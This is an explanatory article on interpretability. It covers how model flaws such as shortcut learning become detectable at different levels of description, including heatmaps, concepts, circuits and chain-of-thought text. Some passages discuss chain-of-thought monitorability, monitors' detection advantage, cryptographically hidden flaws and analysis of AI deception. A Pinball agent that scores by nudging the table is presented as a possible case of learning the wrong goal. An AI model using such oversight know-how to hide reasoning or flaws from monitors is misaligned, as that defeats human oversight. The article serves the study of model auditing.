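# The level of description at which a model's flaw becomes detectable

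## What a level of description is and what it means to detect a flaw there

A trained AI model can be described in more than one way. An engineer can list its answers, map the parts of an input that drove an answer, name the concepts that the model represents internally, or trace the components that compute the result. Many language models also write out reasoning before they answer. Some flaws are visible in one of these descriptions but not in the others. Most of the tools for producing these descriptions come from interpretability, the study of what a model has learned and what causes its behaviour. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) treat it as still an open question whether those tools catch the failures that behavioural tests miss.

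### One flaw in several descriptions

Suppose a hospital group trains an image classifier to find pneumonia in chest X-rays. Two percent of the images come from a clinic that admits only confirmed pneumonia patients and puts a tag in the corner of each image, so every tagged image shows pneumonia. The classifier learns to answer "pneumonia" whenever the tag is present and relies on the lungs in every other image. The test images come from the same hospitals, and the classifier gets all of them right.

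This classifier is perfect when judged by its outputs. But a heatmap, which shows how much each part of the input contributed to the answer, highlights the corner of a tagged film rather than the lungs. A list of the concepts behind the answer has printed letters at the top and doesn't include cloudy lung tissue. The circuit, the set of internal components and connections that carry out the computation, leads from edge detectors to letter-shape detectors and then directly to the pneumonia score. If the system also wrote a short justification for each pneumonia diagnosis, the text might well mention cloudy tissue, because justifications for that diagnosis usually do.

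The model's reliance on the tag is a flaw even though it doesn't lower the test score, because a flaw here means any way of working or behaving that violates a stated norm for the task. The norm in this case is that a diagnosis should rest on the patient's body, and a model that relies on the tag instead gives wrong answers when the clinic X-rays its own healthy staff. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) calls such a tag a spurious signal, meaning an input feature that predicts the label in the data but has no meaningful connection to the task. The paper adds that someone with expertise in the subject has to judge whether the connection is meaningful. It also cites a similar real case, a network for hip fractures that relied on the type of scanner.

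### Weights, activations, features and written text

A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic. Its weights are numbers in that chain, billions of them in a large language model, and training adjusts them little by little until the network's answers fit the data. Activations are the intermediate results the arithmetic produces for a particular input, so they change from one X-ray to the next while the weights stay the same. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) describes the input x as the zeroth set of activations. Each layer then uses the weights θ to compute the next set from the one before it, and the last set is the output. Someone with black-box access sees only inputs and outputs, while someone with white-box access also sees the weights and activations.

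Single activations seldom have a clear meaning, since one unit often responds to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore treat a layer's activations as the coordinates of a point and look for features, which are directions in that space that tend to be active when a particular concept is present. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) recounts an early sign of such directions from 2013, when subtracting a language model's vector for "man" from its vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gave a point close to "queen". A common tool for finding features is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite activations as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. This dictionary is one workable vocabulary for describing the activations, but Joshi and colleagues stress that a good rewriting doesn't establish that it is the only possible vocabulary,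 or the one the model uses.

A probe, a simple classifier that reads one property from the activations, takes less work. A successful probe shows that the activations contain information about the property, but not whether the network uses it. For example, a sound pneumonia classifier may encode in its middle layers that a film has a tag, yet never use that information. To find out whether the information matters, researchers have to change it and observe the output. Circuits are meant to show whether the network uses such information. The survey *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) describes a circuit as a fixed computational unit, made of activations and the pathways between them, that processes features.

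Language models have a further level of description, their written reasoning. A language model produces text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, and each token becomes part of the input for the next. The text it writes before its answer, called its chain of thought, therefore carries some of the computation, though not necessarily all of it. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) distinguishes a faithful chain of thought, which reflects the model's actual reasoning, from a monitorable one, which lets a reader tell whether the model is doing something dangerous. Monitorability requires that whenever a harmful action needs reasoning, the incriminating part appears legibly in the text.

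### A level as an observation map

Each of these descriptions reduces a model and one or more of its runs to something smaller. A level of description is an observation map, a fixed rule O that takes the weights θ and the inputs x and returns a description O(θ, x). At the level of outputs, the rule keeps only the final answers. At the level of input parts, it returns a heatmap; at the level of concepts, a list of features with their strengths; and at the level of circuits, a diagram of components and how they influence each other. For written reasoning, the rule returns text, and since language models usually pick tokens partly at random, the same model and question can give different descriptions on different runs.

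Floridi's *The Method of Levels of Abstraction* defines a close equivalent in the philosophy of information. There, a level is a finite set of observables, each a variable with a declared range of values and a statement of the feature it stands for. In Floridi's wine example, a taster records acidity and bouquet, while a buyer records maker, vintage and price. The two lists serve different purposes, and neither is a deeper account of the bottle.

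It matters what the rule leaves out and which inputs the observer may choose. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) sets up an extreme case, in which a language model receives another network's weights as text and cannot run that network. Joshi and colleagues illustrate the general point with two iron filings, only one of them magnetised. Looking at them, weighing them and picking them up will never tell them apart, but a magnet will. In the X-ray case, the ordinary test images are like the scales and an image editor is like the magnet. Pasting the tag onto films of healthy lungs flips the flawed classifier's answers, with no need to look inside it. Adebayo and colleagues build their experiments on this test. Their spurious score is the probability that a model switches to the suspect class when the signal is added to an image it had assigned to another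 class. They treat a model as spurious above 0.85 and as normal below 0.1. So even outputs, the plainest level, can expose this flaw to someone who already suspects the tag.

### Detectability as a monitor's advantage

"Visible" is too loose a word for comparing levels, because it leaves open who is looking. Let a monitor be any person, program or model that reads a description and either raises an alarm or doesn't. Its advantage is

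advantage = P(alarm | flawed model) − P(alarm | sound model),

where the monitor gets the description and nothing more. A monitor that always raises the alarm catches every flawed model and has an advantage of zero. A perfect one scores 1. Medical statisticians use the same difference to rate diagnostic tests, under the name of Youden's J. A flaw is detectable at a level if a monitor with a stated tool and a stated budget has an advantage above zero there.

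Some invented numbers for the pneumonia classifier show how much the word "stated" matters. Suppose heatmap tool A lights up the corner of a tagged film in 95 per cent of cases if the model is flawed and 15 per cent if it is sound, while for tool B the figures are 80 and 60 per cent. On untagged films, every heatmap lies on the lungs. A monitor who knows about the tag asks for one tagged film. A monitor who doesn't know draws films at random, and only 2 per cent of them are tagged. With tool A, each draw then has a 0.02 × 0.95 = 0.019 chance of producing an odd heatmap if the model is flawed and a 0.02 × 0.15 = 0.003 chance if it is sound. Over ten draws, the alarm rates are 1 − 0.981¹⁰, or about 17 per cent, for a flawed model and 1 − 0.997¹⁰, or about 3 per cent, for a sound one.

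| Monitor | Heatmaps read | Alarms, flawed | Alarms, sound | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knows of the tag, tool A | 1 tagged | 0.95 | 0.15 | 0.80 |
| Knows of the tag, tool B | 1 tagged | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Does not know, tool A, alarm at first odd heatmap | 10 random | 0.17 | 0.03 | 0.14 |
| Same | 100 random | 0.85 | 0.26 | 0.59 |
| Same | 400 random | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| Does not know, tool A, alarm at third odd heatmap | 400 random | 0.98 | 0.12 | 0.86 |

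The level is the same in every row, but the advantage ranges from 0.14 to 0.86. Knowing what to look for helps as much as seeing hundreds more heatmaps. A bigger budget can reduce the advantage if the monitor keeps using a rule that flags flaws too readily, because false alarms accumulate. A monitor who sees only the answers on the ordinary test set has zero advantage at any budget, since a flawed and a sound classifier with perfect scores give identical answers.

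False alarms like those in the table have also occurred in a real experiment. Adebayo and colleagues tested four heatmap methods on models that they had checked did not depend on a visible tag, and all four methods still put noticeable weight on the tag.

An experiment by Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, comes close to measuring the advantage directly. They trained 100 image classifiers that relied on a planted artefact and 100 that did not. They then trained another classifier to tell the two groups apart from the explanations alone, using 70 models of each kind for training and the remaining 30 of each for testing. Because the test had equal numbers of flawed and sound models, the advantage is twice the accuracy minus one. When the artefact was a small square in pictures of flat shapes, accuracy was 80 per cent with heatmaps and 72 per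 cent with extracted concepts, giving advantages of 0.60 and 0.43. With the same square in pictures of three-dimensional shapes, accuracy was 100 per cent with heatmaps and about 60 per cent with concepts, giving advantages of 1 and roughly 0.2. Changing only the pictures widened the gap between the two levels from 0.17 to about 0.8.

### Finer and coarser descriptions

Suppose a procedure g turns description D₁ into a coarser description D₂, for example by cutting a full list of features down to the five strongest. Any monitor for D₂ can also be used on D₁ by applying g first, and it will raise the same alarms. So whatever advantage a monitor has on D₂, some monitor has at least as much on D₁. If no monitor can find a flaw in D₁, then none can find it in D₂ either.

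In information theory, the same result is called the data processing inequality: computing on data never adds information about anything else. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, explain why it misleads in practice. An encrypted message formally contains everything that the plain text contains, but a reader who can't break the cipher learns nothing from it. They therefore define information relative to a family V of predictors that the observer has the computing power to use. The usable information in X about Y is how much better the best predictor in V can predict Y when given X. Decryption is a computation that raises the message's usable information for an ordinary reader from almost none to plenty, an increase that the classical inequality rules out.

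The argument about g holds for a monitor with limited resources only if the monitor can run g. Weights and inputs together determine every activation, so in principle they are the finest description available and contain every flaw in the network's own computation. In practice, a person reading a billion weights gains no advantage from this. Heatmaps and feature dictionaries help by doing in advance some of the computing that the monitor can't do. A malicious builder can exploit the same gap between what a description contains and what a limited reader can extract from it to hide a flaw cryptographically.

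Input parts, concepts, circuits and written reasoning don't form a hierarchy in which each level can be computed from the one below. The heatmap of a tagged film shows that the evidence is in the corner, but not whether the network responded to letters, a bright patch or a scratch. The list of concepts includes "printed letters" without giving their location on the film, so neither description can be computed from the other. A circuit diagram comes closer to containing the concepts, but researchers usually prune it to the components that affect the answer, which removes any concept that is active but has no effect on it. A chain of thought spans hundreds of successive runs of the model, and a diagram of the run behind a single token doesn't determine the rest of the text.

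Floridi illustrates this with a chess game watched by an observer who can see only the files, the columns that run from one player to the other. A rook that advances along its file seems to stand still, a bishop looks like a rook moving sideways, and captures seem to happen at random. A second observer who sees only the ranks, or rows, watches a different and equally puzzling game. Neither view is more detailed than the other, but together they determine every position on the board. Partial descriptions of a network can complement each other in the same way, and a flaw that shows in neither may show when they are combined.

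### Whether anyone can read it, explain it or expect it

Reports of a flaw "found" at some level often mean different things, partly because a description can contain information that its intended reader cannot use. Cardozo and colleagues give a clear example. In their tests with three-dimensional shapes, a trained classifier recognised the flawed models almost without error, even from heatmaps of images that lacked the artefact and belonged to unrelated classes. People see nothing suspicious in those heatmaps. The result deserves some caution as evidence about oversight, because the classifier had learned from 140 models, half of them with the same planted artefact. Someone who faces a new kind of flaw has no such collection to learn from.

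First detection also differs from diagnosis. If the model labels all the clinic's healthy employees as having pneumonia, the flaw is first detected in the outputs, and an engineer who then opens a heatmap is explaining a fault she already knows about. A convincing diagnosis is weak evidence that the same tool would have revealed the flaw to someone who didn't already suspect it. The diagnosis starts from a model known to be flawed, so it doesn't measure the second term of the advantage, the alarm rate on sound models. The engineer also knows which image to open. Adebayo and colleagues' practical advice for heatmaps likewise depends on a prior suspicion. They recommend confirming reliance on a visible signal by computing heatmaps for inputs that contain the suspected signal, and for the class that it goes with.

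The same researchers tested the difference between a known and an unknown flaw on 200 people, who rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. Some learned beforehand that spurious signals might be involved. Among those without the warning, the median rating of a flawed model was 3 for each of the three kinds of explanation (heatmaps, concept scores and lists of influential training images) and 4 with no explanation. None of these groups clearly rejected the model. With the warning, the median fell to 2 for concept scores but stayed at 3 for heatmaps and training images. The concept method measures reliance on concepts that a user defines in advance, so it can score a spurious signal only if someone already suspects that signal and includes it.

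### Marr's three levels

Researchers in this field usually take the idea of levels from the neuroscientist David Marr, who held that understanding any information-processing system requires describing it at three levels. The computational level states what problem the system solves and why. The algorithmic level describes the representations and procedure it uses. The implementation level describes how these are physically realised. *Multilevel Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks* (He, Achterberg and colleagues, 2024), which argues that researchers should work at all three levels, uses Marr's example of a cash register. The register computes addition. One procedure for this is to add decimal digits from the right and carry, and either gears or silicon can implement it.

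These forms of explanation only partly match Marr's levels of description. A norm such as "judge by the lungs" belongs to his computational level because it says what the system is supposed to compute, so comparing outputs with the norm is also work at that level. Lists of concepts are relevant to his question about representations. A chain of thought is an output that looks like a statement of the procedure, but it may not describe the procedure accurately. Heatmaps don't clearly fit any level, because they show which inputs mattered but not the system's purpose or method.

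Circuits are harder to assign to a level. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) puts circuits and sparse autoencoders at the implementation level, next to the recording of single neurons in brains. One could object that the same network runs unchanged on different chips, so in Marr's terms a circuit is still part of the procedure and only the chip is hardware. An older version of the scheme, in *From Understanding Computation to Understanding Neural Circuitry* (Marr and Poggio, 1976), fits circuits better. It has four levels, including one between the algorithm and the hardware at which an algorithm is committed to particular mechanisms, and this is roughly what circuit research looks for.

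The deeper mismatch is that Marr's levels classify questions about a system, whereas levels of description classify what a monitor can observe. He et al. apply Marr's levels to deception by an AI system. At the computational level, one asks what counts as lying and what purpose it serves; at the algorithmic level, how the model represents the truth and the intention to mislead; and at the implementation level, which components carry out the deception. Evidence from activations could bear on any of these questions. Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues (2024) make a similar distinction in *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience*. They treat neurons, circuits and whole modules as degrees of abstraction within the implementation level, and call such degrees orthogonal to Marr's levels of explanation.

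Some flaws are best explained at a level that none of the four descriptions covers. Ku and colleagues discuss an experiment in which OpenAI's GPT-4 had to count the letters in a list. It was right 97 per cent of the time when the answer was 30 and 17 per cent when the answer was 29. GPT-4 was trained mainly to predict the next token, which rewards probable text, and 30 presumably appears more often in writing than 29. The researchers who ran the experiment had predicted the result from that training objective before they tested it. The outputs were enough to detect the flaw. A circuit diagram might show how the count goes wrong, but the training objective explains why the network favours round numbers.

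## Flaws visible in which parts of the input a model uses

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) makes a heatmap by dividing a model's output among the pixels of its input. It has revealed many of the best-known flaws found with heatmaps. In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (2019), Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues applied LRP to image classifiers and to networks that play video games.

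### Passing relevance back to the pixels

LRP begins once the network has produced a score, say 10 for "horse". The method treats that score as a quantity of relevance and passes it back one layer at a time. A neuron's relevance goes to the neurons that fed it, in proportion to what each of them contributed. If z_ij is the contribution of neuron i to neuron j, usually i's activation times the weight between them, then neuron i receives

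R_i = Σ_j (z_ij / Σ_k z_kj) × R_j.

The fractions for each neuron j add up to one, so the total relevance stays constant and the pixel scores sum to the output.

A simple example is a network with two input pixels, two hidden neurons and one output. Pixel A, in the corner of the photograph, has the value 1, and pixel B, on the animal, has the value 2. The first hidden neuron computes 3A + 0.5B = 4 and the second computes A + 0.5B = 2. The output is twice the first plus the second, which makes 10. The heatmap method works backward to divide this 10 between the pixels. The first hidden neuron contributed 8 and the second contributed 2. Pixel A supplied 3 of the 4 units in the first neuron, so it gets 6 of the 8, and B gets the other 2. Each pixel supplied half of the second neuron's value, so each gets 1. A gets a total of 7 and B gets 3, so the heatmap is brightest in the corner.

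An older kind of heatmap uses the gradient, which measures how much the output would change if a pixel changed slightly. Here the gradient is 7 for A and 1.5 for B, so the two methods give different proportions even in this tiny network. The choice of method can determine whether a reader sees what a network has learned to use. In the Atari game Breakout, a good player digs a tunnel through a wall of bricks and lets the ball bounce behind it. Lapuschkin and colleagues found that LRP assigned increasing relevance to the tunnel as a network learned this strategy, while gradient maps assigned it none.

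The basic rule also has weaknesses. If two contributions nearly cancel, such as 5 and −4.9, the rule splits one unit of relevance into 50 for one neuron and −49 for the other. Practical versions therefore add a small number to the denominator or handle positive and negative contributions separately. The basic rule also always assigns zero relevance to a pixel with the value zero, even if its blackness is informative. A heatmap thus depends on the choice of rule as well as on the model.

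### The horse classifier and the source tag

In the most famous case, Lapuschkin and colleagues compared two classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a public benchmark of 9,963 photographs showing 20 kinds of object. One was a Fisher vector classifier, an older design that summarises the statistics of small image patches and feeds them to a linear model. The other was a deep neural network first trained on ImageNet, a much larger collection. Their average precision on horses was almost the same, at 80.5 per cent for the Fisher vector model and 81.6 per cent for the network.

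The heatmaps showed that the network relied on the horse and rider, while the Fisher vector model relied mostly on a small source tag in the lower left corner. Researchers had used the benchmark for almost a decade without noticing that about a fifth of the horse images, in both the training and test data, carried such a tag. The images had these tags because they came from the same online picture library.

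When the team then cut out the tag, the Fisher vector model no longer recognised the horse, while the network's answer stayed virtually unchanged. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car in a meadow, the Fisher vector model answered "horse". Researchers call this the Clever Hans effect, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was watching people's reactions.

The heatmap gave the first sign of this flaw, since the scores gave no hint of trouble and nobody suspected the tag. The model's outputs on edited images then confirmed it. The case is weaker evidence about heatmaps in general, because one success doesn't show how often they raise false alarms. *Feature salience* (2026) challenges heatmaps on this ground, arguing that they follow how strongly a feature stands out in the image rather than how much it reveals about the label. If so, a conspicuous tag might light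 up in a model that had learned nothing from it, as happened in Adebayo and colleagues' tests. The objection fails for the horse classifier because the edits changed its answers, but an overseer who had only the heatmap couldn't have ruled it out.

### A flaw that showed only across many heatmaps

The deep network also used a shortcut, although it had looked sound next to the Fisher vector model. Lapuschkin and colleagues missed the shortcut when they inspected the network's heatmaps by hand for all 20 classes. They found it with their Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy), which sorts the heatmaps of a whole dataset into groups.

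SpRAy computes a heatmap for every image of a class and shrinks each one, to a 20 by 20 grid in the experiments. It then links each heatmap to the ones most similar to it and records the links in a matrix W. A diagonal matrix D holds the number of links each heatmap has. The simplest version of the method computes the eigenvalues of L = D − W, and the number of zero eigenvalues equals the number of completely separate groups of heatmaps.

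Suppose two heatmaps are bright in the corner and two are bright on the animal, and each is linked only to the other heatmap in its pair. The eigenvalues are 0, 0, 2 and 2, so there are two groups. If a weak link of strength 0.1 joins the pairs, the eigenvalues become 0, about 0.1, 2 and about 2.1. Only one is now exactly zero, but the jump after the second value still indicates two groups. Analysts look for this jump, called an eigengap, and then look at a few heatmaps from each group.

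SpRAy sorted the Fisher vector model's heatmaps for horse pictures into four groups: horses with riders, tags in upright pictures, tags in wide pictures, and show-jumping hurdles. The photographs themselves formed one main group, as did the deep network's heatmaps, so the four groups reflected how the Fisher vector model worked.

In one group of the network's aeroplane heatmaps, the relevance unexpectedly lay along the top and bottom borders. The network accepts only square images, so the team had filled the missing strips by copying the pixels at the edge, and in aeroplane photographs those strips were mostly plain blue. When the team filled the strips with mirrored content or random noise instead, or cropped the image, the aeroplane score fell, most of all with noise. Adding sky-blue strips to photographs without aeroplanes raised their aeroplane score. The network didn't rely mainly on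 the borders, but if used outdoors it might well detect aeroplanes in an empty sky.

People probably missed this when they looked at the maps one by one because a warm strip above an aeroplane looks like harmless attention to the sky. It becomes odd only when it recurs in the same place across many images. The two inspections used the same tool and the same level of description, but differed in how many heatmaps the monitor compared with each other.

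### Shortcuts in models trained without labels

These classifiers learned from labelled images. Many current systems are instead built on a foundation model, which learns general-purpose representations from a large collection of data without labels for any particular task. Engineers reuse the same model for many purposes, so a flaw in it can pass into every system built on it. Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024) looked for such flaws in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*. Since there is no "horse" score to trace back, they used an extension of LRP that divides the similarity between two images among pairs of features, one from each image.

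They first studied PubMedCLIP, a foundation model for medical images. They trained a classifier on top of it to recognise COVID-19 in chest X-rays, using 2,597 older images from the US National Institutes of Health and 535 from a collection on GitHub. The classifier reached 88.6 per cent accuracy, averaged over the two classes, but on the GitHub images alone it raised a false alarm for 40 per cent of the patients without COVID-19. The heatmaps suggested a reason, showing that PubMedCLIP represented two COVID-19 images as similar because both had printed text on them. Splitting the classifier's outputs by image source would also have revealed the false alarms. The heatmaps required no knowledge of the sources, and they located the fault in the foundation model before it was applied to any particular task.

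General-purpose models relied on similar shortcuts. CLIP, which learns by matching images to captions, treated two images of garbage trucks as similar partly because of a logo in the corner. Its accuracy at telling types of truck apart fell from 85.0 to 80.5 per cent when Kauffmann and colleagues put the logo on every image. Two other models, SimCLR and BarlowTwins, responded to the people in photographs of fish and hardly to the fish. When the researchers kept only pictures with people and rebalanced the classes, SimCLR's accuracy fell from 82.2 to 78.6 per cent and BarlowTwins's from 83.1 to 75.6 per cent. These losses are modest, which is partly why ordinary testing overlooks such shortcuts.

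### How well the methods find shortcuts now

Recent tests have produced more mixed results than the early discoveries. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, trained classifiers on nine versions of five image datasets with known shortcuts. Most versions had only 1,000 images, with as few as 10 in the groups that contradicted the spurious pattern. They then tested whether SpRAy could sort the images by the feature behind the shortcut. The sorting was usable in five of the nine versions. It was almost perfect when the feature was background brightness, but failed completely when the feature was a person's gender, which the classifier used as a clue to blond hair.

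SpRAy also performed poorly on a watermark, the kind of feature it had become known for detecting. In this test every face had a watermark, and only its opacity correlated with the label. In one small group, 20 per cent of the assignments were correct. Standard clustering algorithms rarely gave usable results, so the researchers drew the groups by hand on plots, already knowing what they were looking for. They doubt that someone without that knowledge could do the same.

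Sorting every image correctly is harder than noticing that something is wrong, so SpRAy is more useful for detecting flaws than these results suggest. Some of its sorting failures even revealed features that nobody had planted. In a set of tissue images, SpRAy grouped the pictures by a black bar that happened to occur in only one class, and in the blond-hair data it often grouped them by background colour. Delzer and Bender didn't test whether the classifiers relied on these features, so they may be real shortcuts or false alarms.

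Newer methods add statistical tests but are somewhat less general. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) divides images into blocks and ranks the blocks by their relevance to each of three models: the audited model, one trained to predict a sensitive attribute such as sex, and a reference model trained on balanced data. If the audited model's ranking resembles the attribute model's ranking even after subtracting what the reference model explains, the audited model probably uses the attribute. This method pools the rankings of all images, which can hide a shortcut confined to some of them, as Achara, Manickam and colleagues (2026) show in *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups*. They compare the rankings image by image and then group the results, and in five datasets they found several distinct patterns side by side,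 with different error rates. But the auditor has to name the attribute first, so the method can't discover a shortcut that nobody has thought of.

Sources disagree on whether a heatmap can reveal a shortcut when the feature behind it is missing from the image. In *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025), a classifier had learned to recognise sheep by a planted patch. Grad-CAM, a popular heatmap method, did not reveal this shortcut on a misclassified image without the patch, and the paper recommends searching the training images instead. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), a textbook, planted a white square in the corner of automobile pictures. Its classifier scored 98 per cent on test images with the square and 63 per cent on clean ones. The textbook calls Grad-CAM the more trustworthy detector when the square is absent, because the model still relies on that corner.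 Both could be right, since an empty corner can be evidence against "automobile", but a monitor can't count on this.

One sensible response is to test each heatmap before trusting it. *Explaining AI-Image Detection* (2026) accepts a heatmap as an explanation only if deleting the region it highlights changes the model's score more than deleting what the best trivial map highlights, and the difference is statistically significant. The trivial maps are random noise, a blob in the centre and the outlines in the image, none of which depends on the model. This rule would screen out many heatmaps that merely look convincing, but it can't help if the monitor never examines an image that triggers the flaw.

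### Where the model looks and what it responds to

A heatmap shows only where in the image a model responded, so the monitor has to find out by other means what it responded to. Delzer and Bender describe one method, the counterfactual explanation, in which an algorithm changes the image as little as possible, while keeping it realistic, until the model's answer changes. In one example, the algorithm changed a smile classifier's answer by making the watermark more opaque, without altering the mouth. This identifies the opacity as the cause, whereas a heatmap would have marked only the corner containing the watermark.

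Another remedy is to divide the input into something other than pixels. Kauffmann and colleagues studied a simple detector of manufacturing defects that compares each new picture with its nearest neighbours among pictures of sound products. The pixel heatmaps showed no clear fault. They lay mainly on the real defects, with some unexplained relevance scattered over the background. The researchers then split each image into coarse and fine patterns (low and high frequencies) and traced the relevance to those. This made the fault clear, because the scattered relevance came mostly from the finest detail. When they switched to a better way of shrinking the images, which removes such detail, the share of defective products that the detector missed rose from 4 to 26 per cent.

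Some signals have no specific location in the input. *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* (Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues, 2022) trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race from medical images. On X-rays from datasets they had not trained on, the networks had an AUC between 0.91 and 0.99. The AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random member of a group above a random non-member, so 0.5 is guessing. In *Demographic Bias of Expert-Level Vision-Language Foundation Models in Medical Imaging* (2024), radiologists given the same task did only marginally better than chance.

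The team ran several tests to find where in the images the information was. Covering the regions that heatmaps had marked lowered the AUC, but it stayed at 0.67 or above. Removing any one square of a 3 × 3 grid made little difference, and a single square on its own was usually almost as good as the whole image. The networks also worked on images stripped of coarse structure or of much of their fine detail, and performed above chance at 4 × 4 pixels. In *Reading Race* (2021), an earlier version of the study, a group including four radiologists examined a sample of mammogram heatmaps and found no pattern that could explain the predictions.

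Researchers still disagree about what the networks use to predict race. Gichoya and colleagues found that body-mass index, breast density and recorded diseases predicted race poorly on their own, and that networks trained on images from a single hospital or type of equipment could still predict it. *RadDiff* (2026) attributes the predictions largely to how the images were taken. *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* (2026) cites evidence that the number of pixels in each shade of grey is enough to identify race. These counts contain no information about position, so if a model relied on them, a heatmap would have no particular region to highlight.

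The concern is that a diagnostic model could use the same signal that a race-prediction network is trained to find, without anyone noticing. That signal is often available to diagnostic models. *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure* (2026) found that race could be predicted from the representations of three image encoders, with an AUC of 0.68 to 0.78 on one large set of chest X-rays. Pixel heatmaps are poorly suited to showing whether a given diagnostic model uses that information.

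### Adversarial perturbations

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, chosen to change the model's answer even though a person sees little or no difference. It often looks like faint noise. A classifier that changes its answer in response violates the norm that its answer should depend on what the picture shows.

A simple linear classifier shows how tiny changes to many pixels can change a model's answer. Suppose an image has 10,000 pixels with brightness between 0 and 1, and each pixel's weight is either 0.1 or −0.1. An attacker brightens every pixel with a positive weight by 0.01 and darkens every other pixel by the same amount. Nobody would notice a change of one per cent, but each pixel's change adds 0.001 to the score. Together they add 10, which may be enough to change the answer.

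LRP would accurately report the adversarial change as an extra 0.001 of relevance on every pixel, but this wouldn't help anyone find the flaw. The heatmap of the original image gives no warning either, because the model's answer there is correct. Delzer and Bender point out that an adversarial example also reveals nothing about the concepts a model relies on, so algorithms that produce counterfactual explanations have to avoid such changes. The flaw is easier to detect in the outputs, because someone who has both versions of the image, or can search for the second, only needs to compare the two answers.

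### Whether the Pinball agent has a flaw

Lapuschkin and colleagues also studied a network that plays the Atari game Video Pinball better than people do. After long training, its heatmaps were concentrated on the ball and a few high-scoring targets, not on the flippers, the levers meant for hitting the ball. When the researchers watched the games that produced these heatmaps, they saw that the network controlled the ball entirely by nudging the table, never hard enough to trigger the tilt penalty. It steered the ball through one target exactly four times, which earns an extra ball, then moved it to another target and scored there repeatedly.

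The researchers argue that one game with heatmaps is enough to show that the agent neglects the flippers, whereas a person watching the screen would need many games to notice. The comparison is fair for casual watching but weaker for a careful look at the outputs, since counting how often the agent pressed each button would presumably have revealed the neglect too.

The heatmap does not show whether the strategy is wrong. The agent was trained to score points, and it does this extremely well within the program's rules. But a real pinball machine would tilt after a few such shoves, so the agent has learned the wrong thing if the goal is to play pinball. The researchers call the behaviour fine for an Atari game but possibly unacceptable elsewhere. They consider the Breakout agent's tunnel an appropriate strategy, although it also exploits the game's layout, and human players use it too.

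*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) defines a shortcut relative to the task. The task determines which features are relevant, and a model takes a shortcut when it relies on irrelevant features that correlate with the right answer. A classifier that tells waterbirds from landbirds by the background takes a shortcut if its task is to identify the bird, but not if its task is to identify the habitat, and its heatmap would be the same in both cases. Hardly anyone would dispute which features the horse classifier should use, so its heatmap seemed to show the flaw directly. With Pinball, someone first has to decide whether the task was to score points or to play pinball.

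## Flaws visible as concepts in image models

To find out what a model responded to in the region a heatmap marks, researchers look for the concept inside the model, treating it as a direction in activation space. A printed tag, for example, tends to shift a layer's activations in much the same way across images. A unit vector v represents the direction of this shift, and projecting an image's activations onto v gives the strength of the concept in that image.

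Researchers can choose a concept and collect labelled examples of it, or they can run an algorithm that finds recurring directions without labels and then work out what each direction means.

### Concepts from labelled examples

*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors), the best-known method that uses labelled examples. To test whether an image classifier relies on stripes to recognise zebras, an analyst gathers pictures of striped things and a set of random pictures, runs both through the network, and trains a linear classifier to separate their activations at one layer. The concept activation vector is perpendicular to the boundary between them and points to the striped side. Thirty pictures from an image search were enough for some concepts.

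So far this is only a probe, and the network might encode stripes without using them. TCAV therefore measures how the zebra score h changes when the activations a move a little way towards "striped". For a picture x, this sensitivity is

S(x) = ∇h(a(x)) · v,

where ∇h is the gradient of the score with respect to the activations. The TCAV score is the share of zebra pictures for which the sensitivity is positive:

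TCAV = (number of zebra pictures with S(x) > 0) / (number of zebra pictures).

For example, a layer might have two units and a concept vector v = (0.6, 0.8), and four zebra pictures might have gradients (2, 1), (1, −0.5), (−1, 2) and (0.5, −1). The sensitivities are then 2.0, 0.2, 1.0 and −0.5. Three of the four are positive, so the score is 0.75. Because only the sign counts, a concept with a tiny but consistent effect can get a perfect score.

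Any set of pictures, even a random one, produces a vector. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the procedure, typically 500 times with different random pictures, and discard the concept unless its scores differ significantly from 0.5. In GoogLeNet, a widely used image classifier, this test removed some misleading high scores for "dotted" in the zebra class and kept "striped". The method also confirmed a suspicion that the network's "apron" class was sensitive to the concept "female".

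To check TCAV against a known answer, the team trained four networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a caption printed in each image, and varied how often the captions were wrong from one network to the next. Each network's accuracy on pictures without captions then showed roughly how much it relied on the picture itself, and the TCAV scores closely matched that accuracy. Fifty people also looked at heatmaps from two of the networks and judged whether the caption or the picture mattered more. They were right 52 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

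The direction itself can be wrong, though. If most of the striped examples stand on grass, v may partly represent "grass". *On Background Bias of Post-Hoc Concept Embeddings in Computer Vision DNNs* (2025) found clear background biases such as this in standard networks and concept datasets. More subtly, the direction that best detects a concept may not be the direction in which the concept moves the activations. Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) work out the difference in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*.

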